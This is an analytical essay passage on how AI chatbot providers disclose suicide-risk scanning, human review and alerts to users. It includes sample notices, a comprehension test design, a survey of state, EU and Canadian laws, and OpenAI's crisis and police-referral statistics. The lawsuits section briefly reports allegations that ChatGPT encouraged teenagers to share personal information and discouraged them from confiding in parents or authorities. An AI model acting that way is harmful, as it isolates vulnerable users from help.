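The notice needs three layers. Everyone should see the essential facts at sign-up, before typing anything personal. The settings page should repeat them and add details, such as who the reviewers are, how long they keep a flagged chat and what has changed since the user joined. At the moment of risk, the app should show only the facts that could affect what the user does next, and put them below the helpline numbers so that the user sees the help first. Users need to make any complicated choices before then because, as one of Kwesi and colleagues' participants put it, "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

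Plain wording makes clear who may do what. "Authorised personnel may escalate conversations to appropriate third parties" should become "Our staff may read your chat and text your sister", which is shorter and less ambiguous. The teenagers in *Trust-Enabled Privacy* (2025), a study of social media, often censored themselves when they weren't sure who would see a post. A vague notice could lead chatbot users to do the same.

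The notice shouldn't sound like a threat. "We monitor all conversations and report dangerous behaviour" makes the user sound like a suspect. "We check chats for signs of danger so that we can show you where to get help" describes the same software and explains its purpose. Explaining the benefit may matter, because in *LLMs for health* (2026) people's willingness to disclose was more than twice as strongly associated with perceived benefits as with perceived risks. The notice should also rule out consequences that users fear but the provider doesn't intend, but it must still mention the police if they may come.

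Users have a real choice only if they can refuse without losing access to help. Providers can offer this choice for training, research and trusted contacts. If a provider won't let anyone turn off the safety check, it should say so and suggest a service with different rules to users who object. Optional data uses should be off by default, because many people will never open the settings. Obar calls notice and choice "a great place to start, but a terrible place to finish", and a protective default also helps people who don't read the notice.

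### A notice for adults

This sign-up notice follows the rules of Nora's fictional provider.

> Who can see your chats
>
> You're talking to software, not a therapist. The secrecy rules for doctors and therapists don't cover these chats.
>
> We check every chat for signs that someone is in danger, so that we can show you where to get help. The software makes mistakes. Our staff may read a chat it picks out, even if you're safe.
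>
> Nobody watches chats live, and we don't send help. We don't call the police about suicide. We may call them if you threaten someone else.
>
> If you might hurt yourself, call a crisis line or the emergency services. Some crisis lines won't send anyone unless you agree. See which.
>
> You can't turn off the safety check. These choices are yours:
>
> Use my chats to train the AI: off
>
> Tell someone I trust if staff are worried about me: not set up

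The notice has about 140 words and takes about 35 seconds to read. It leaves out details about storage periods and court orders, which belong in the settings.

When Nora writes that she wants to die, the app could show this below the helpline numbers:

> Staff may read this chat, but nobody is watching it live and we don't send help. If you might hurt yourself tonight, please contact one of these services.

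### A notice for teenagers

The next notice is written for a provider that alerts a linked parent after a human review, warns the teenager first, and lets her choose another adult if home isn't safe. Maya would see it before accepting her mother's invitation.

> If you link your account with your mum's, she won't be able to read your chats. But our software checks them, and if you write about killing or seriously hurting yourself, our staff may read what you wrote. If they think you're in danger, they'll message her. They won't do that just because you're sad, lonely or angry. We'll tell you before we message her. We'll tell her we're worried about self-harm, but we won't show her what you wrote. She'll probably ask you about it. The chatbot can't stop this, even if it promises to keep a secret. If it would be unsafe for her to know, you can choose another adult here, and we won't tell her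 you did. We can be slow, and we miss things. If you need help now, call a helpline or the emergency services. You don't have to link. You can unlink later, but we'll tell her if you do.

The sentence about being sad, lonely or angry tells Maya that she can have a bad day without her mother hearing about it. The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) similarly did not want ordinary sadness or loneliness reported to parents, but they accepted alerts about explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Parents in the same study also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying. A provider that offers those alerts has to list them in the notice. Otherwise Maya might write about sex because she has read that only self-harm leads to a message.

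### A comprehension test with a pass mark

Providers should test whether people understand a notice, because asking them if it is clear doesn't show that they do. Testers should come across the notice during normal sign-up, on their way to another task, because people read more carefully when they know their reading is being tested. The provider should then remove the notice and ask about particular situations, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the possible answers.

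| Question about Nora | Right answer | What she might do if she gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She writes that she wants to die. Might staff read it? | Yes | Confide something she meant only for software |
| Will the company send someone to help her? | No | Wait for help that isn't coming |
| Will the company call the police because she is suicidal? | No | Hide how much danger she is in |
| She threatens her flatmate. Might the company call the police? | Yes | Think that no chat ever reaches them |
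| She is writing a story about suicide. Might staff read it? | Yes | Assume that the notice doesn't apply to her |
| Do a therapist's secrecy rules cover the chat? | No | Rely on legal protection she doesn't have |

Each question needs its own pass mark, because a high average score could hide one dangerous misunderstanding. With 300 testers, the provider could require at least 252 right answers to every question, counting "not sure" as wrong. Reaching that mark on a question would be good evidence that more than 80% of similar readers understand the point it tests.

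The question about sending help also needs a stricter limit. No more than eight of the 300 should answer "yes", which would suggest that fewer than 5% of readers believe the tool will send help. Even that may be too many for a very large service. Roughly 1.2 million people show a crisis signal on ChatGPT each week, and if 5% of them expected someone to come, that would be 60,000 people. The reminder at the moment of risk therefore repeats that the tool will not send help.

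The 300 should be people who have recently had suicidal thoughts, since they may not understand a notice that calm office workers do. This is feasible, as Varadarajan and colleagues recruited many such people through an online research panel. The provider should have support available during the test. Another group should answer the questions without seeing the notice, to show what people would guess without it. The provider should also ask the first group again a month later, because Nora signed up a year before her crisis. If the notice fails on a question, the writer should revise the relevant sentence and test it on new people.

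### Detecting whether users fall silent

A notice can pass this test and still make people say less. To check whether it does, the provider could give the notice to a randomly chosen half of its users eight weeks before the rest. It would not falsely promise secrecy to anyone in the meantime.

The obvious measure is the share of users in each half who show a crisis signal, but these signals are so rare that detecting a change takes many users. If 0.15% of users normally show one in a given week, the provider would need about a million users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in that share with one week of data. Over eight weeks, perhaps 1% of users would show a signal at least once, so about 150,000 in each half would be enough.

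A fall in signals could still mean either that users are disclosing less or that they are describing the same thoughts in milder words that the classifier misses. To help tell which, an independent university could survey users in both halves anonymously. It would ask whether they had thought of suicide in the past two months and, if so, whether they had told the chatbot, held something back or told a person. If 50% of users with suicidal thoughts normally tell the chatbot, about 390 such respondents from each half would be enough to detect a fall to 40%. The provider shouldn't try to measure what users hold back by recording text they delete before sending, because that would be a worse intrusion than the one the notice describes.

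The survey should also cover what people did instead of confiding in the chatbot. The notice may have done some good if fewer people confide in the chatbot but more call a friend or a crisis line, though it has probably done harm if they tell nobody. An independent group should review the results every week and be able to stop the rollout if people who saw the notice seem to be getting less help.

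If the notice does silence people, the provider should test versions that differ by a single sentence to find out which sentence is causing it. Clearer wording might help if users have misunderstood that sentence. But if they fall silent because they understand that staff may read their chats, they are objecting to the practice, and the provider should consider reading fewer chats or asking before it reads them.

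## What the law requires providers to disclose

Most of the notice drafted for Nora's provider goes beyond what American law requires. State chatbot laws mainly require providers to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer them to a crisis line when they mention suicide. Few of these laws address who reads the conversation afterwards. European law gives users much broader rights to information, though they have to ask for some of it.

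### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. A chatbot falls under the law if it gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The test doesn't depend on how the company markets the chatbot, so the law probably covers much more than Replika and Character.AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, though a court could disagree.

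The law exempts customer-service bots, some voice assistants, and video-game characters that can't discuss mental health or self-harm. It also wouldn't cover software that only sorts a crisis line's messages, because that software doesn't talk to the texter.

An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Under the protocol, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts must see a referral to a crisis service. The operator must publish "details" of the protocol on its website, but the law doesn't specify which ones. A company could probably comply by describing its helpline banner without mentioning the staff who read flagged chats. It also doesn't have to show these details at sign-up, where Nora might see them.

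The other notices are about the chatbot itself. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must always tell her that she is talking to AI, and during a continuing conversation it must remind her and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for her or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. Maya would not learn from any of these notices that software checks her messages or that her mother might get an alert.

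From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and the office will post data from the reports online.

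Operators count each referral separately, so five banners shown to the same user would count as five. They don't have to count human reviews, alerts or police referrals. The law limits the official report to the listed items and excludes personal information, so operators can't add those figures to it, though they could publish them elsewhere.

A person injured because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. But Nora couldn't use SB 243 to sue over a failure to warn her that staff might read her chat, because the law doesn't require that warning.

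California's general privacy law partly fills the gap for data sharing. It requires the companies it covers to disclose the categories of data they collect, why they collect it, whether they sell or share it, and how long they keep it. But categories can be broad, and Nora is unlikely to realize that "service providers" could include a contractor who rates her conversation.

### What changes for Californian teenagers in 2027

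Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes much of the warning Maya should have had. From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows users under 18 must tell teenagers with linked accounts, in clear and age-appropriate language, that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects a risk to their safety or well-being.

If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline. A company can therefore comply without alerting a parent. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, required the operator to notify a linked parent within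 12 hours of a substantial risk appearing.

The exception for a dangerous parent is useful, but the operator doesn't have to ask the teenager whether home is safe, or tell her about the alert before contacting the parent.

After such an alert, the operator must keep the conversations that indicate self-harm for at least three years. A separate rule requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot. This rule apparently applies even if their accounts aren't linked, and it has no exception for a child whose home is dangerous. The law also preserves parents' existing rights to request a child's data. A promise that a parent will never see the conversation may therefore be too strong in California.

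Adam's Law requires chatbots' memory of past conversations to be off by default for children, but its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. A provider could probably keep using something like OpenAI's safety summaries while the child's memory setting is off. Providers should disclose this on the settings page, because a teenager would reasonably think that "off" means the chatbot keeps nothing from past conversations.

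By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The law sets no pass mark. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, including when the harm results from a missing notice about parental alerts.

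Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special notices to minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The text doesn't postpone the deletion, so California appears not to require the three-hourly reminders for those six months, though a sensible provider would keep sending them.

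### New York and the other crisis laws

In New York, an AI companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and for referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). This section of the law doesn't require the operator to publish the protocol or tell users that software is checking what they write.

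Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, reports that the law has applied since 5 November 2025 and that the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Providers must tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not communicating with a human. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, a narrower test than California's. The provider of a general chatbot could argue that its product isn't designed to do this.

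New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, chatbots may not encourage minors to keep their conversations secret or discourage them from seeking help. They also may not use information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session. Unless the law has a safety exception, this last restriction could prohibit the kind of safety summary that California allows. A provider may need different rules and notices for teenagers in the two states.

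Washington and Oregon have chatbot laws that also take effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that both require operators to detect signs of self-harm, refer users to crisis services and publish their protocols. Oregon also requires an annual public report and "additional intervention" if a user continues to express distress, but the law doesn't define "additional intervention". One operator might show the helpline again, while another might contact someone. Operators should define the term in their notices so that users in Oregon know which to expect.

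Virginia considered a bill that would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases, but didn't enact it. Colorado's new law, which also takes effect in January, will require reports on how often a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harm behaviour, according to its sponsors' press release, *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (EIN Presswire).

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts 12 states that enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026. All 12 require reminders that the user is talking to AI, which suggests that legislators have worried more about users mistaking the chatbot for a human than about users not knowing that humans may read their chats.

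### Utah, Illinois and Washington on health data

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, restricts data sharing rather than only requiring a notice about it. It bars suppliers of mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing a user's identifiable health information, or anything the user types, with any third party (Utah Legislature, 2025). The law firm Alston & Bird lists exceptions for sharing that the chatbot needs to function and for sharing with health providers if the user consents. Suppliers also can't customise advertisements using what someone discloses, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*.

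This protects users who never open a privacy policy, but the law covers few products. Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a two-part test for coverage. The conversation must resemble a confidential talk with a therapist. In addition, either the supplier must present the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. Nora's general chatbot might not qualify, even though she uses it this way.

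Utah requires providers to tell users that the chatbot isn't human. Users must see this notice before their first use, after seven days away and whenever they ask, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Alston & Bird's list of exceptions to the limits on data sharing doesn't mention emergencies, so a provider that wants to alert a user's relative in an emergency should get clear consent in advance.

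Illinois bans companies from providing therapy through AI. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI only for supporting tasks. Before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

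The Act's consent rule is one of the strictest in these laws, but it protects people who already have a therapist bound by confidentiality. The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot may fall outside it too. Someone who can't afford a therapist and confides in ChatGPT therefore gets less protection from this rule.

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers a much wider range of products than the state's new chatbot law. Since March 2024, most companies that handle consumers' health data have had to publish a separate privacy policy for that data, listing the types of data they collect, why they collect it and the categories of third parties that receive it. The Act covers mental-health information and inferences about it, so a suicide-risk score linked to Nora's account would probably be covered.

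A company needs consent to collect or share health data beyond what is necessary for the service a consumer has requested, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can ask for a list of the third parties that received their data, but the list wouldn't include the company's own reviewers, because they aren't third parties. Consumers can also sue. The Act doesn't exempt charities, so a crisis line that repeated the Loris arrangement with texters in Washington would have to show that it had de-identified the conversations, which would put them outside the Act.

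### A proposal for compulsory human review

California's AB 1988 would require human review and require operators to tell users about it. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the chatbot would show a warning and a link to 988 when software first detected a credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others. The warning would explain that a second such statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation until a person had reviewed it. The chatbot would not reply during the pause, which only a human moderator could end.

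Users would therefore know before making a second statement that a person would read the first. But the published policy could also allow the moderator to notify contacts or the authorities, which the required warning doesn't mention. During the pause, the operator couldn't give the user any assessment of her risk, which would spare her an amateur diagnosis but make a reviewer's mistake harder to correct. The bill sets no deadline for the review, so if the queue were long, Nora could wait hours for the moderator, cut off from the only conversation she was having that night.

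### Rights to information in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about mental health as a special category of data. A provider may use it only under one of several exceptions, such as explicit consent or protecting the life of someone who can't consent. The EU's highest court has ruled that the stricter protection also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data, so it very likely applies to a suicide-risk score. A general aim of preventing harm, like the one in OpenAI's European privacy policy, isn't enough on its own to permit using such data. This restriction probably helps explain why Facebook didn't run its suicide-detection system in the EU.

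When a provider collects data from a user, it must tell her the purposes, the legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipients, and how long it will keep the data or how it decides this. The information must be concise and in plain language, particularly for children. The provider must also tell her before it uses the data for a new purpose. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries "for a limited time", which looks weak against the retention requirement unless users can find the criteria elsewhere.

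Users can also request a copy of their data. If Nora lived in Berlin, she could ask for any safety summary about her, although a provider may withhold material to protect other people's rights. In a 2023 case, a former customer and employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his records. The same court held that he was entitled to know when and why the records were viewed each time, but generally not the names of the employees who viewed them. By the same reasoning, Nora could ask when and why staff opened her chat. The answer would be close to the individual notice that OpenAI doesn't promise, but she would get it only if she asked.

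Under article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service that suspects a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The article doesn't require the service to tell the user. It generally won't apply when a user threatens only their own life, because suicide isn't a crime in most of Europe.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services, and it is unclear whether that includes chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT fits this definition because it saves what users type, but its main function is to generate answers, which lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote the DSA. If the DSA does apply, article 14 may matter more to users, because it requires the terms of service to explain the tools used to moderate content, including algorithms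 and human review. A provider could still argue that checking for suicide risk to show a helpline isn't content moderation.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge led to Canadian proposals for rules, mainly on when AI companies must report dangerous users to the police. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses already allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay.

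If a provider covered by this law sent Nora's details to an ambulance service in that way, it would have to tell her afterwards. But a different exception lets companies report suspected crimes to the authorities on their own initiative without telling the user afterwards. A new duty to report threats should therefore specify when the user is told about the report, with a delay if telling her would endanger someone.

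### The federal inquiry and the states' suits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they inform users and parents about risks and data collection, and how they use or share what people reveal in conversations. The inquiry does not require the companies to disclose anything to users, but the FTC can still act against deceptive claims, as it did against BetterHelp and Cerebral.

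State consumer-protection laws also prohibit deception. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. Arizona also claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

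These are allegations, and some or all may concern events before OpenAI launched its teen protections in August. OpenAI says it has built safety protections for children and will continue to improve them. The reported allegations concern OpenAI's public statements about safety, not hidden human review. A win for the states wouldn't require other companies to disclose who reads chats, but it would make it riskier for them to make claims they can't support. For example, a company that advertises parental alerts might have to show that parents receive them.

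### What each law requires

In the table, "no duty" means that the law doesn't specifically require the provider to tell the user about that step, though another law may.

| Jurisdiction | Scanning | Human review | Data sharing | Alerts to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Publish details of the crisis protocol | No duty | No duty; the general privacy law requires categories | No duty |
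| California, Adam's Law (from July 2027) | Publish how the chatbot responds to detected harm | No duty | Publish how the company follows the limits on children's data | Tell linked teenagers that alerts are possible, and when one is sent |
| New York, 2025 law | No duty, although scanning is compulsory | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Washington and Oregon chatbot laws (from January 2027) | Publish the crisis protocol | No duty | No duty | No duty |
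| Utah | No duty | No duty | Mostly banned | No duty |
| Illinois | Therapists: written notice of AI used with recorded sessions | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Purposes of collecting health data | No duty | Categories of recipients; a list on request | Only where the alert counts as sharing |
| EU, GDPR | Purposes and legal basis | Dates and purposes of access, on request | Recipients or their categories | Recipients or their categories, with exceptions for some official inquiries |
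| EU, DSA, if it applies | Moderation tools, in the terms | Its role in moderation, in the terms | No duty | No duty to tell the user about a police report |
| Canada, federal privacy law | Purposes | No duty | Purposes and likely consequences | Written notice after an emergency disclosure |

The human-review column has the fewest entries. None of the American laws in the table requires a provider to tell an adult that a person will read or has read her conversation, or that the provider has reported her to the police. Since deception cases depend on what a company has told users, a cautious legal department has a reason to publish as little as possible.

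None of the laws in the table specifically requires a provider to disclose how long a review takes or that nobody is watching the chat live.

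## Publishing figures on crisis signals and what followed

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. None of these laws required OpenAI to publish that estimate. Nora can learn from a good notice what could happen to her conversation. She could also learn from published figures how often it happens, but this one shows only how many people write things like she did.

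Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* suggests that no AI company of this size had shared such data before. OpenAI has since published several other figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, police referrals and government requests for data. Each has a narrower use than a reader might assume.

### What the 0.15% measures

OpenAI gave two shares for each of three risks.

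| Risk | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, at 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people show signs of suicide risk and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

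The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A message like "I sometimes wish I wouldn't wake up" might therefore be counted even if its sender isn't. Windows Central wrongly reported that the messages had "those same indicators". The number of users with any suicidal thoughts is probably higher than 1.2 million, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

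OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside clinicians check its definitions, and then looking for such conversations in real use. It doesn't say how many conversations it examined or whether it corrected the results for detection errors.

Those errors matter because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a system which finds a useful share of them will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the software finds all of them but wrongly flags another 0.05%, giving an estimate of 0.15%. If an update doubled the wrong flags to 0.10%, the estimate would rise to 0.20%. With 800 million users, 400,000 more people would appear to show signs of suicidal planning, even though users' messages hadn't changed.

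OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" and that later ones might not be comparable. If the next estimate falls to 0.10%, users may be doing better, or the company may have narrowed its definition. OpenAI could show which by running the old and new methods on the same week's conversations and publishing both results.

A weekly share also can't show how many people are affected in a year. With 1.2 million people writing about suicide each week, the yearly total is between 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, and about 62 million, if they are different people each week. A provider could find the true number by counting each user once over the whole year.

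In the same post, OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT had cut by 65% the share of replies about suicide that fell short of its standards, but it didn't give the starting rate. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met the standards 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The standards are also partly a matter of judgement, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

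### The report on teenagers' use

OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the same day Common Sense Media published its tests of parental alerts. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* in The Indian Express.

The average could be this low even if a few teenagers use ChatGPT very heavily. If 985 of 1,000 teenagers spent 11 minutes a day on it and the other 15 spent four hours, the average would still be only about 14 minutes. Those 15 would be the ones to worry about, although long use alone doesn't show that a teenager is in trouble. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* adds that over 80% of the sessions longer than three hours included at least one prompt about learning, but a session would count even if every other prompt was about something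 else.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway. If 40% of similar chats without a reminder stopped just as soon, the reminder would account for fewer than ten percentage points. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a small random group.

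These figures describe time and schoolwork, and Mint rightly points out that they don't prove the safeguards work when something goes wrong. A parent deciding whether to rely on alerts would learn more from the number of linked accounts, the number of alerts sent and the usual delay.

### More than 200 police referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and claimed that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies were involved, what kinds of threat there were, how many arrests were made, or how many users the cases came from.

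Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives a rough earlier baseline of about 15 to 30 referrals a year. More than 200 in one quarter is at least 27 times that rate.

Referrals can rise 27-fold without an equal rise in threats on ChatGPT. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report the account it had only banned in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. A lower threshold produces more referrals from the same conversations. ChatGPT may also have gained users, and OpenAI may have hired more reviewers. A single total can't separate these causes.

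The total doesn't appear to include suicidal users. OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, Brian Fishman, gave evidence in November to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. That fits OpenAI's published policy, but OpenAI should say beside the number what the referrals concerned, because a frightened user could easily assume that some of the 200 were people like her.

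The company supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news reports. One was about the Brazilian farmer whose lawyer disputes the accusation, and the other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) may describe the same Florida case. It reports that a referral to the FBI led to the arrest of a man accused of threatening to kill his ex-girlfriend. Arrests like these show that police sometimes consider a referral serious enough to act on. But the company chose these two cases, which are only 1% of the total, and the other 198 could include many prevented attacks or many needless visits.

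A count of referrals also leaves out the cases that staff considered referring but didn't. Before Tumbler Ridge, employees argued for calling the police and managers decided against it, so a quarterly total of referrals would not have included that case. A useful report would include the number of cases investigated in depth, how many of those OpenAI referred, and how many of the rest it later learned had ended in violence.

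### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. In it, OpenAI will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and "other community safety issues", and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and supporting data.

OpenAI promised to share "meaningful findings" but hasn't committed to particular figures, so it will decide which findings qualify. Rijo points out that it made no promise to publish referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or error rates for its age estimates. It is also unclear whether suicide counts as a community safety issue. If it does, the report could include trusted-contact and parental alerts for the first time.

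A regular schedule still improves on occasional blog posts, because readers can notice when a measure disappears. For that to work, OpenAI would have to set its list of measures in the first edition and explain any later change.

### Requests from the authorities

Police and other agencies can also ask OpenAI for data. These requests should be counted separately from referrals, which OpenAI initiates. The company's report for the second half of 2025 gives the number of requests it received and how many led it to disclose data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the numbers received in the following six months.

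| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Account details, such as name, email address and payments | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content, such as the text of chats | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Law enforcement agencies can make emergency requests for user data, and OpenAI may disclose it if the company believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The police might make such a request if a relative reported that Nora was missing and had been confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025, and that request concerned one account.

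That low share could mean OpenAI protects its users carefully or failed people in danger. It could also mean most requests were incomplete, concerned accounts OpenAI couldn't find, or arrived after the emergency had ended. A short list of reasons for refusal would let readers tell these explanations apart. OpenAI also doesn't report suicide emergencies separately from kidnappings or threats of violence.

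Emergency requests nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, but so did requests for account details. The increase may therefore reflect police forces learning that they can ask OpenAI for data rather than a rise in emergencies.

These numbers are fairly reassuring for users who wonder whether anyone outside OpenAI might read their chats. The 62 disclosures of content in late 2025 covered 84 accounts, out of hundreds of millions. The numbers don't include conversations that OpenAI's own staff and contractors read. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, which is surely far larger.

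### Other companies and the crisis lines

OpenAI is hard to compare with its competitors because the companies have published different kinds of information. Anthropic's test scores measure how well Claude replies to people at risk, so they can't be compared with an estimate of how many such people there are. Google's post about its hotline card and Meta's about parental alerts explain how the features work. Character.AI's weekly email gives a parent figures about one teenager, which helps the parent but doesn't let an outsider judge the service. Facebook once published how many people it had helped first responders reach, but not how many of them had been in danger.

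From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report their crisis referrals. This should give outsiders at least one number for every large company, but they will still need to know how many people used each chatbot.

Crisis lines have published more about what happens after someone discloses suicidal thoughts. Crisis Text Line has reported more than once how many conversations involve imminent risk and how many of those end in a rescue, so its figures can be compared over time, unlike OpenAI's single estimate. Reports from 988 centres go further and list dispatches with and without consent separately.

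The 3% of crisis-line conversations with imminent risk can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 0.15%, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts people in a week. They also measure different degrees of danger, and most people open ChatGPT for something unrelated to their mental health. The gap therefore doesn't show that texters are 20 times more likely to be suicidal. The crisis lines' figures also cover only a short period after the conversation, so they show that an ambulance went but not whether the person was glad of it a month later.

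### From counting signals to reporting outcomes

OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers the first step in a process that may continue with a review, an alert and a visit. To report the later steps, a provider has to choose what to count at each one and use the same unit throughout.

OpenAI's child-safety reports are a good model for explaining what a figure counts. They state that the company may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. Without that explanation, readers might assume that the 126,597 reports from the first half of 2026 represent 126,597 offenders. A crisis report needs a similar explanation, since one person who writes about suicide on ten evenings could produce ten flags, three reviews and one alert.

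Providers could also publish waiting times, since OpenAI already reports some. The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish yearly counts of their moderation decisions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, explains that the accompanying data include median handling times in hours, and that "0 hours" means up to 30 minutes.

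For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each contains, which can misrepresent how long most people waited. Suppose staff handled 1,000 cases of one kind in a median of two hours and ten cases of another kind in a median of 50. The published figure for the category would be 26 hours, although nearly everyone waited far less. It would still be 26 hours if the case counts were reversed and nearly everyone had waited longer. In a crisis report, the provider should instead calculate the median from all the cases together and add how long the slowest 5% took.

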